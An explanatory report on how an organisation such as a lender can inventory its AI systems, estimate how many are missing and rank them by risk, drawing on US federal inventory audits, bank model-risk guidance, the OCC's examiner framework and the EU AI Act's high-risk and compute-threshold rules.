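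GAO and the IRS disagreed about whether an AI tool with three uses should be listed once or separately for each use. The IRS had developed the tool to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units later used it to choose returns with a high risk of noncompliance. The IRS kept all three uses in one entry and argued that they had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries because the programmes affect different groups of taxpayers and each use may have its own risks. GAO has the better argument when the list is used to choose what to test, since a test on one group's returns may not show how the tool performs on another's.

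The IRS and GAO also disagreed about an entry that combined a tool that translates computer code with a chatbot that answers questions about the code. The IRS considered them one use because programmers used both in the same workflow. GAO replied that each tool worked independently and did a different job, so the IRS should weigh their benefits and risks separately.

Splitting a system into separate entries can also hide a risk. If the lender lists the assistant's chat function and its refund tool separately, the first looks like a program that only writes text and the second like ordinary payment software. Neither entry shows that a customer's message can trigger a payment. The lender should list parts together when they jointly produce an outcome, and list uses separately when their purposes, permitted actions or affected people differ.

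How a company divides its systems into entries can also change how many tests it runs. A lender that tests one in ten entries would run five tests on an inventory of 50, but ten if it split the same systems into 100 entries. Changing the definition of what belongs on the list has a similar effect. GAO notes that under federal guidance, agencies were to include all regression models, a common type of statistical model, in 2023 but not in 2024. US bank guidance also now defines "model" more narrowly, so a bank that relies on its existing model list may leave out some AI systems.

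### How complete the US federal inventories are

The published US inventories are unusually detailed, and auditors have checked parts of them. Government Executive reports that the consolidated list for 2025 contains 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies labelled 445 of these (about 12%) as high-impact, including 215 reported by the Department of Veterans Affairs. The list leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It also includes planned and retired systems, and only 1,818 of the uses were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

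The total number of listed uses is a poor measure of how fast AI use is growing. Government Executive calculated a 105% increase from an early count of 1,757 uses for 2024. Agencies that had missed the deadline later brought the 2024 list to 2,133, FedScoop reported, which reduces the increase to 69%. Some of the remaining growth came from changes in reporting. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said the agency's jump from 18 uses to 425 reflected fuller reporting, especially of research and development, rather than a major change in its AI use.

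Agencies also revise which uses they count as high-impact. They listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists and found that 32 had lost their higher-risk label and eight had gained one. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, which is the current federal test. FedScoop adds that some agencies removed the high-impact label around an April 2026 deadline for such uses to meet minimum safeguards or stop.

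Even a correctly labeled system may not have had the right tests. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on safeguards such as pre-deployment testing and monitoring. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that agencies did this work, though the missing information doesn't prove that they skipped it.

Audits give better evidence of which systems agencies left out altogether. The IRS inventory of June 2025 omitted ID.me's identity checks, which involve biometric technology, and several tools that criminal investigators use to gather information online. Officials responsible for the missing systems told GAO that they knew about the IRS's AI rules but didn't know the rules covered contracted AI. Investigators also worried about revealing sensitive work, though they later planned to submit seven more uses of AI. GAO suggested giving each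 sensitive system a brief entry in the main inventory and keeping the details in a separate restricted list.

The IRS also added many systems to its internal inventory late. It had started 43 AI uses before August 2022 but did not list them until 2023 or later. Work on another system, meant to identify possible insider threats, began in November 2022, but the IRS did not list it until June 2025. A company that updates its list once a year could likewise use a new system for months before anyone considers testing it.

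The Department of Agriculture's inspector general compared the department's AI inventory with its security register. Of the 82 AI uses in operation, 73 were missing from the register and had started without the required security authorisation. Anyone who used the register to choose which systems to test would have missed most of the AI that the department already knew about.

None of these audits shows what share of all federal AI is missing from the inventories. GAO looked for gaps by reading documents and interviewing officials, which can prove that an inventory is incomplete but can't reliably measure how much it omits. Published inventories are also shorter than internal ones, because agencies may withhold sensitive uses and some research. In December 2024, the IRS had 107 AI uses on its internal list and published 49.

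The evidence on private companies is thinner. APRA's review points to weak controls over unapproved tools and to embedded AI that firms can't fully see into, but it doesn't give the number of systems missing from firms' lists. Financial firms in Singapore will soon have more reason to look for missing systems. The country's central bank issued AI risk guidelines in October 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives October 2027 as the date the first requirements take effect. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes an industry handbook, based on the draft guidelines, that covers how to identify AI use and build an inventory.

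### Estimating how many systems are missing

A company can roughly estimate how many AI systems it has missed by comparing two searches. Suppose the lender's staff reported 40 systems and 30 appeared in its logs, with 20 in both. The lender then knows of 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 systems.

Staff declared 20 of the 30 systems in the logs, or two thirds. If they also declared two thirds of all the lender's systems, then their 40 declarations are two thirds of the total, which makes the total about 60:

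$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of systems on the two lists, $m$ is the number on both, and $\hat{N}$ is the estimated total. About ten systems are therefore missing from the inventory. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that systems that staff declare are as likely to appear in the logs as systems they don't. Even if that is true, the numbers are so small that chance could make the estimate wrong, and the true total could be anywhere from 50 to about 70.

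In practice, the searches are unlikely to be independent. A system that the whole company uses is easy to remember and leaves a lot of log traffic, while a tool that one team uses occasionally is easy to miss both ways. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose the lender really has 75 systems:

| Systems | Declared | In logs | On both lists | Known | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
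| Used across the company | 20 | 20 | 16 | 24 | 25 |
| Used by one team | 20 | 10 | 4 | 26 | 50 |
| All | 40 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 75 |

The bottom row has the same list sizes and overlap as before, so the formula still gives 60, but 25 systems are missing rather than ten. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct totals of 25 and 50. The lender can also see where to search, since 24 of the 25 missing systems belong to single teams. However, only four single-team systems are on both lists, so a real estimate for that group would be very uncertain.

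The estimate can also be too high if staff mostly declare approved tools while IT searches the logs mainly for unapproved ones, because the overlap is then too small. If only ten systems appeared on both lists, the formula would give 120. Poor matching has the same effect, for example when the logs show "Copilot" and an employee declared the same tool as "meeting notes".

Both lists also have to identify AI systems. The Department of Agriculture found nine AI uses in both the inventory and the security register, but an estimate also requires a count of all the AI systems in the register. As of March 2026, the department was still exploring how to flag AI systems there.

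Finally, the formula doesn't count systems that neither search could ever find. If staff mistake an AI feature for ordinary software and its traffic looks like the rest of the product's, it will be on neither list. The lender would have to add any such features to the estimate, and its best chance of finding them is to ask the vendors.

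## Ranking systems by how much harm a failure could do

The lender now has to sort the 50 systems on its list into risk tiers. Banks have been doing this the longest, because they used statistical models for lending decisions long before they had chatbots. In 1997, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on how to examine credit scoring models.

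### The 2011 guidance and the yearly review

In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on "model risk", the risk of harm from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew it.

In bank guidance, a "model" is usually a formula that estimates a number, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The 2011 definition covered almost any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. The regulators wanted the most important models to get the most rigorous checks, but they also expected banks to review every model at least once a year. That was a lot of work for a bank with hundreds of models, many of which hardly mattered,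 but it meant someone would look again at a model the bank had wrongly dismissed as unimportant.

Banks had good reason to treat the document as a requirement, although the regulators called it guidance. GAO concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. This finding appears in *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion article about the guidance that followed.

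### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a model must be a "complex" quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theories. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories.

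The regulators want banks to pay most attention to models with high materiality, which depends on a model's purpose and exposure. Exposure means how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, and a bank can measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio involved. Assessing purpose takes judgement, but a model that helps a bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't.

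Exposure or purpose alone can make a model material. For example, a model the lender used to price $2 billion of home loans would be material because of its exposure, and one it used to calculate a figure that regulators require for a $20 million portfolio would be material because of its purpose.

The regulators call a model's likelihood of being wrong its inherent risk, which is separate from materiality. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions it needs, and also depends on data quality. The regulators warn that even a sound model can be high-risk if people misuse it. The lender would face this problem if it used a credit scorer built for car loans to score small businesses.

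If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Banks can easily neglect the last step, as the lender did when it added the refund tool to its assistant.

The new guidance drops the general expectation that banks review their models every year. How often a bank validates a model now depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes and how much data is available. Banks should normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use it before then if it adds controls, such as limits on how it is used. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. A flexible schedule makes sense, because yearly validation is too infrequent for a model that changes every week and may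 be too frequent for one that never changes. But a bank that wrongly decides a model is immaterial now has no fixed date for reconsidering that decision.

The guidance also has less force than its predecessor. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. Its principles also apply to models that a bank buys from vendors.

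The guidance is incomplete as a basis for safety testing because the regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. If the lender's credit scorer wrongly refuses a reliable borrower, the lender loses some interest, but the borrower may lose the chance to buy a home. A company that ranks systems only by its own possible losses will do too little testing for failures that harm other people.

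The regulators also excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore doesn't cover the refund assistant or the email drafter, but the regulators still expect a bank to decide how to govern them through its own risk management. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation. The American Banker article agrees that the old framework suited language models badly, but objects that the regulators removed it without replacing it.

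### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled that gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, which gives its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use AI. Following an executive order, US agencies now call AI "super intelligence". The term includes systems that aren't smarter than people, such as ordinary chatbots and fraud filters.

Under the framework, a bank may rank its AI uses by the potential consequences of a failure, the degree of human oversight, and the "transfer of agency" (roughly, how far the bank lets the system decide and act in its place). Technical sophistication is not a criterion. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

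Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists more specific factors that a bank could consider. Several would raise the refund assistant's rank. It has high autonomy because it pays without review, it has permission to move money, and it reads sensitive account data. Reversibility depends on the mistake, since the lender can easily correct a wrongly refused refund but may struggle to recover money sent to a fraudster. A bank may also consider whether it can explain the system's decisions, where the system came from and which other systems depend on it.

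The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it or the system acts on it. A "human on the loop" watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The lender would have a human in the loop if an employee had to approve every refund. If the employee only watched the refunds go out and could switch off the tool, that would be a human on the loop, and some wrong payments would be sent before the employee reacted.

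The OCC also tells examiners to adjust their work to the materiality of the "use case". Ranking uses instead of models is helpful because a bank can then put the refund assistant and the email drafter in different tiers even if they share a model. A bank may classify each use before deployment and again after a material change.

The framework sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own AI. The OCC also describes the framework's tiering method as illustrative. A bank that ignores the document breaks no rule, but it would be wise to read it, because examiners may base their questions on it.

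### The state examiners' playbook

Many US banks have both state and federal examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The playbook covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026), so it includes systems that the federal regulators left out in April.

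By November, state regulators were making AI part of their routine examinations of banks and other financial firms, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). The playbook may matter more to a small lender than either federal document, because the lender may hold far less than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC's examiners don't supervise it if it isn't a national bank.

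### Five systems under three approaches

The choice of approach greatly affects which of the lender's systems look important. The table below gives plausible but unofficial classifications of five of them under the 2011 guidance, the April 2026 guidance and the OCC framework.

| System | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance | OCC framework, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scorer, which refuses some applicants automatically | A model, high priority | A model, high materiality | High: serious consequences and no review of some refusals |
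| Payment agent, which follows fixed rules to send out approved loans | Probably not a model | Not a model | High: moves large sums without review |
| Fraud filter, which flags suspicious payments for staff | A model, high priority | A model, high materiality | Depends on which mistakes staff can catch |
| Refund assistant | Probably not a model, because it writes text | Excluded as generative and agentic AI | High: pays customers without review |
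| Drafting assistant | Probably not a model | Excluded as generative AI | Low: an employee reads every draft |

The payment agent contains no trained model, so it is ordinary software under the April guidance, which is about estimates that might be wrong. Under the OCC framework, it could still be one of the lender's riskiest systems, because it could send a $300,000 loan to the wrong account. Both treatments are reasonable for their own purposes. The lender should put the agent in the top tier, which sets how much testing it gets. The kind of testing depends on the system's design, and the agent's tests will be simpler because programmers can check fixed rules much more completely than they can check a language model.

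The April guidance covers neither the refund assistant nor the drafting assistant, so it gives no reason to treat them differently. The OCC's criteria do distinguish between them, because only the refund assistant can act without an employee.

The answer "a person reviews the output" can be misleading on a form, as the fraud filter shows. The lender's staff review every payment the filter flags, so they can correct its false alarms, but they never see the fraudulent payments it misses. Their review therefore does nothing to reduce the risk of missed fraud, which is probably more expensive than false alarms.

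The lender ranks the credit scorer first, because it affects every applicant and most of the lender's income, followed by the payment agent, the fraud filter and the refund assistant. These four are in the high tier, and the drafting assistant is fifth, well below them in the low tier. The order within the high tier is debatable, but it matters much less than the gap between the fourth and fifth systems.

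### Sorting all 50 systems

To sort the rest, the lender needs a rule that its staff can apply without a long discussion of each system. It starts with the consequences of a failure:

- **Serious:** the failure could cost someone a loan or a job, or cause losses of more than $100,000 before anyone notices.
- **Moderate:** the losses could reach $10,000 to $100,000.
- **Minor:** the losses would stay below $10,000.

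Systems whose failure could do serious harm go in the high tier, those that could do moderate harm in the medium tier, and those that could do minor harm in the low tier. If a person properly checks every output before it takes effect, a high-tier or medium-tier system moves down one tier.

| Consequences | Nobody checks every output first | A person checks every output first |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 6 systems: high | 4 systems: medium |
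| Moderate | 10 systems: medium | 7 systems: low |
| Minor | 8 systems: low | 15 systems: low |

The ranking puts 6 systems in the high tier, 14 in the medium tier and 30 in the low tier. The tool that screens job applicants is in the medium tier because a recruiter reads every application before rejecting anyone. If recruiters started to trust the tool's recommendations and stopped reading the applications, it would belong in the high tier, even if the software stayed the same.

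The refund assistant only just counts as serious. It pays about 1,000 refunds a week at $30 each, and staff compare the totals with the fee records once a month. In the worst case, it could wrongly pay 4,000 refunds, or $120,000, before they noticed. With weekly checks, the figure would fall to $30,000 and the assistant would drop to the medium tier. Better monitoring can therefore justify a lower tier, but only while staff keep doing it.

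The rule ignores how likely each system is to fail, which is reasonable before testing because the lender usually has little idea of the failure rate. Finding out is one of the main reasons to test. If the lender ranked systems partly by guesses about their reliability, it might skip the tests that would show the guesses were wrong. Once it has test results or records of past failures, it should use them in the ranking.

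### How scores can put risks in the wrong order

Many companies also include likelihood, often by scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. The resulting scores can put risks in the wrong order, even though they look more precise than "high" or "low".

Suppose each step on the lender's scales covers a tenfold range. A likelihood of 1 means less than one failure a year, 2 means one to ten, and so on up to 5, which means more than 1,000. A severity of 1 means that a failure costs less than $100, and 5 means more than $100,000. The lender scores three systems, including a marketing tool that sometimes misquotes interest rates:

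| System | Failures a year | Cost of each | Expected yearly cost | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing tool | 20 | $2,000 | $40,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Refund assistant | 2,000 | $30 | $60,000 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Payment agent | 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

The marketing tool has the highest score and the lowest expected cost. The refund assistant and the payment agent have the same score, although the payment agent's expected cost is more than eight times as high.

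This happens because the scores are ordinal: they give the order of the categories but not the distance between them. A severity of 5 can be thousands of times worse than a severity of 1, but multiplying the scores counts it as only five times worse. Adding the scores works better when each step on a scale is a tenfold increase, but here it gives all three systems a 6, which avoids the wrong order but doesn't help the lender choose.

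The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these grids can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one. They can do worse than chance when frequent failures tend to be mild and rare failures severe. Many AI systems may fit that pattern, since a company would quickly notice an expensive daily failure and fix the system or switch it off.

A company with reasonable estimates should multiply the estimates themselves, as in the "expected yearly cost" column. A company without them can avoid the worst errors by putting any system whose failure could have severe consequences in the top tier, whatever its other scores. Similarly, under the April guidance, either a model's purpose or its exposure can make it material. The lender's sorting rule doesn't multiply anything, but it is still crude because it puts losses of $99,000 and $101,000 in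 different tiers, though they are practically the same.

### Why use a crude ranking at all

The alternative is to have experienced people judge each system individually. They could consider details that no form covers, such as a vendor's bad reputation. But a recent news story or a persuasive manager might sway them, and they could treat two similar systems differently because they discussed them months apart. A fixed rule at least assigns the same tier to two systems with the same answers. If the rule produces a bad result, the lender can find the part responsible and correct it for every system.

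Research on prediction gives this defence some support. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that simple formulas often predict outcomes better than experts do, even when the formulas give every factor equal weight. But researchers could check those predictions against later results, such as students' grades. Most companies have few recorded AI failures to check their tiers against, so they may not discover that a rule is consistently wrong.

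A rule is also consistent only if different people answer its questions the same way. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), David Ball and John Watt found that assessors could rate the same hazard in public leisure activities very differently, even after long reflection. AI systems may be easier or harder to rate, but there is no obvious reason to expect much better agreement on a vague question such as "How severe would a failure be?"

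The lender can measure agreement by having two employees sort the same ten systems separately and compare their answers. If they disagree about four of them, the questions probably need rewriting. "Can the system send money without approval?" should produce more agreement than "Is the system highly autonomous?" Agreement wouldn't prove that the tiers are right, because both employees could have the same mistaken belief about what a system does.

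Owners have another reason to give low scores. The head of customer service knows the refund assistant well, but a high tier would mean more tests and a later launch. US federal agencies have withdrawn high-impact labels from some systems, and an outsider can't tell whether they withdrew any of them to avoid work.

Part of the answer in the April guidance is "effective challenge", in which experts critically examine a model and its risks. The Federal Reserve and the other two regulators say these experts need enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. The lender could have owners supply only the facts and have someone else assign the tier. It could also check some of the owners' answers against other records, such as the payment system's access list, which would show whether the assistant can issue refunds.

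### When low-tier systems fail together

A tier can also hide differences between the systems in it. In the early 2000s, markets and regulators treated all debt with the top AAA rating as low-risk, whether it was company bonds or slices of complicated bundles of mortgage debt (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025). The lender's low tier similarly includes both 23 systems that could do little damage and seven that are there only because a person checks their work. If the lender recorded the reason for each system's tier, it would know which seven to look at again after cutting the staff who do the checking.

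The 30 low-tier systems may also have a common weakness. Suppose 18 of them are tools that run on the same language model, and each costs the lender $8,000 in a month when it fails. If the tools fail independently, each with a 5% chance a month, the average total loss is 18 × 0.05 × $8,000 = $7,200 a month, and there is practically no chance that all 18 will fail at once. If they instead fail only when a faulty update to the shared model breaks all of them, also with a 5% chance a month, the average loss is still $7,200, but the lender has a 5% chance each month of losing 18 × $8,000 = $144,000. Under the lender's own rule, a loss that large is serious, even though all 18 tools are in the low tier.

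In the April guidance, the regulators recommend assessing risk in aggregate as well as for each model, and specifically mention models that depend on one another or on common data, assumptions or methods. But the guidance doesn't cover generative AI, where many products share a few general-purpose models. The OCC's November framework does cover it, and Morrison Foerster lists interdependencies among the factors a bank could consider. However, the OCC says the framework does not imply a requirement to aggregate AI risk. A bank could therefore follow both documents without estimating its total losses from a single faulty generative model.

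The lender can deal with this by giving the shared model its own entry in the ranking, based on the combined losses of every system that uses it, which would put the model in the high tier. The lender wouldn't have to test all 18 tools thoroughly, because a serious fault in the model would probably appear in several of them, and testing three or four quite different ones would have a good chance of finding it. Occasional random checks elsewhere in the low tier could find systems that the lender ranked too low for other reasons.

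Systems in the low tier will still receive much less attention than the rest, by design. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also wants regulators to go easier on low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). Lighter supervision is sensible if companies have put the right systems in the low tier, but it also makes examiners less likely to notice when they haven't.

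## Systems that the law requires to be assessed

The lender put the tool that screens job applicants in its medium tier, but a law may require an assessment regardless of that ranking. The cost may come out of the same testing budget.

Some laws cover any AI system used for a specified purpose, such as hiring, lending or medical diagnosis, however simple the technology. Others cover any model with a specified property, usually the amount of computation used to train it, whatever people do with the model. The EU's AI Act does both. Suppose the lender opens a branch in Ireland and uses its 50 systems there.

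### How a use becomes high-risk in the EU

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can qualify as "high-risk" through product safety law or a list of uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain both routes with examples. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

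An AI system falls under the product route if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. These laws cover lifts, toys and medical devices, among other things. Second, that product must need a conformity assessment (a check against legal requirements) by a third party. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives the example of AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

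An AI system can be a safety component even if nobody designed it for safety. In one of the European Commission's examples, an AI system makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. If a malfunction could cause an explosion or a carbon monoxide leak, the system is a safety component. An AI system that only schedules the heating is not, because a failure would only leave the house cold or raise the bill.

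Annex III, a list of uses, matters more to the lender because it doesn't make products such as boilers. The list covers only specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The table compares the legal classification of five systems with the lender's own ranking.

| System | Lender's tier | Status under the AI Act |
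|---|---|---|
| Credit scorer | High | Listed, because it assesses whether individuals are creditworthy |
| Fraud filter | High | Not listed, because Annex III makes an exception for detecting financial fraud |
| Payment agent | High | Probably not AI under the Act, because it only follows rules that people wrote |
| Refund assistant | High | Not listed |
| Hiring tool | Medium | Listed, unless an exemption applies |

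Three of the four systems that worry the lender most are outside the high-risk category. The lender must still make sure customers know the refund assistant is an AI, but the Act doesn't require anyone to test whether the assistant pays the wrong person.

The hiring tool, by contrast, is treated more strictly under the law than at the lender. The lender gave it a lower tier because a recruiter reads every application, but the European Commission states that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose is on the list. Human oversight is one of the requirements for listed systems. This seems safer for a law, since a regulator can't easily tell when recruiters have stopped reading the applications.

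Small differences in purpose can also matter. A system that scores individuals for personal loans is on the list, but one that scores only companies, from their balance sheets, is not. The lender would have to check whether each of its credit models scores individuals or companies.

### Which dates now apply

The original Act set the high-risk rules to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. It is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Pages from 2026 give different start dates, and those from that spring may give the old ones because they predate the change.

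| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with additions from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, gives the same current dates. It attributes the delay partly to the European standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management. The Commission's guidelines, due in February 2026, were also late, and more than 110 EU businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European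 Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026).

The new dates also moved the cutoff for older systems. If a vendor first sells a hiring tool in the EU in November 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to that tool unless its design changes significantly. The European Union says this exemption also covers new copies of the same tool sold later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private lender's hiring tool has no such final date. Vendors therefore have a reason to release products before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor.

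### What the provider and the deployer must assess

The Act assigns most of the work to the provider, which for the hiring tool is the vendor. The provider must identify risks, test the system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance, document the results and monitor the system while it is in use. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it.

For most listed uses, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment. Biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside assessor. A vendor can therefore sell a high-risk hiring tool that no independent tester has examined.

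The lender, as deployer, has lighter duties. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using the tool. Before first using the credit scorer, the lender must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes whom the system could harm, how, and what staff would do about it. It doesn't have to write one for the hiring tool. The Act requires these assessments from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

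An impact assessment is useful, but the lender could complete one without testing its system. For example, it could describe the risk that its credit scorer treats older applicants unfairly without comparing any refusals. The Act guarantees that someone tests the vendor's product, but the lender's exact configuration may go untested.

### One hiring tool and the exemption

A provider can avoid almost all of these duties under Article 6(3), which exempts some systems even though their use is on the list. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

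- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review;
- it prepares for an assessment that someone else will make, for example by making files searchable.

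According to the European Commission, these conditions, which providers should read narrowly, are the only test, so the provider doesn't have to show separately that the system is unlikely to cause harm. However, a listed system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them, is always high-risk.

Suppose the vendor offers the lender a hiring tool with five functions, which it also sells as separate products. The Commission's examples suggest how each product would fare:

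| What the product does | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checks professional memberships against an official register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Puts the contents of CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | It organises applications without judging them |
| Finds people who match the recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist | High-risk | It affects who gets considered |
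| Labels applicants "high fit" or "low fit" | High-risk | It evaluates people |
| Looks for bias in past hiring decisions, using anonymous data | Exempt | It doesn't affect current applicants |

The searchable database and the shortlist are much more alike than their results under the draft suggest. Recruiters search a database to find suitable people, so if one of the lender's recruiters types in "five years in lending" and gets 12 names, that looks a lot like a shortlist. The draft is also a little unclear about the database, which it calls a narrow procedural task while citing the paragraph on preparatory tasks.

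The vendor's description can determine whether a system qualifies for the exemption. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Two vendors could sell identical software but describe it differently. One might write that it "stores applications so that recruiters can search them", while the other promises to "find your best candidates in seconds". The first vendor would have a reasonable claim to the exemption and the second almost none, even though an applicant would go through the same process with either product.

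The European Commission tries to limit how much a company can gain from careful wording. A provider must describe its product consistently everywhere, so it can't exclude high-risk uses in the terms of service and then advertise them. The Commission also says that providers can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because it would treat the modules as one system if they jointly influence a decision. If the lender bought all five functions as one connected product, the database would lose its exemption.

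These rules work well against careless vendors, but a careful one could understate what its software does in every description, even if the software ranks applicants in search results by how well they fit the job. That ranking should make the tool high-risk, though someone would have to examine the product as well as the paperwork to notice it.

The profiling bar has a similar weakness, because whether a simple classification counts as profiling depends on its purpose, which the vendor is again the first to describe. Recording that an applicant is 45 years old isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting how well the applicant will perform is.

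A vendor that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Until July 2026, the registration form asked for a short summary of why the vendor considered the system not to be high-risk. The European Union deleted that item to reduce paperwork. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but the lender can now see only which condition the vendor relied on. This makes the database less useful to deployers, whom the European Commission encourages to check it before they buy. If the exemption applies, the lender also does not have the duties of a deployer of a high-risk system.

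The lender could also make a system high-risk through its own use. Its recruiters might, for example, export the database to a general chatbot and ask it to rank the applicants. If the chatbot wasn't already classified as high-risk, the lender has given it a new, high-risk purpose and may take on the provider's duties. But the chatbot may have been high-risk from the start, because the European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

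### Laws that name models by training compute

The Act covers the developer of the lender's language model under separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers of these models must document them and give useful information to companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, including by trying to provoke unsafe behavior. The provider must then reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

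The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities behind systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as one multiplication. A common estimate for a standard language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the threshold. If the developer doubled the training data, the total would be $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, and the presumption would apply.

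The developer has less room for interpretation here than the vendor has under Article 6(3). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because many businesses use it.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses a similar rule with a higher threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers whose annual revenues, including those of affiliates, were above $500 million. The model with $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations would face the EU's systemic-risk rules but not SB 53.

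Training compute is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. But it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of training, and they can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer during use. A threshold that covered only the most capable models when legislators chose it may later cover ordinary ones and miss small, dangerous ones. The Commission can change the EU threshold, which helps if it does so often enough.

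Neither compute threshold measures how much harm the lender's hiring tool could do, because even a tiny model can do serious harm if it ranks job applicants badly, while a huge one that only corrects their spelling probably won't.

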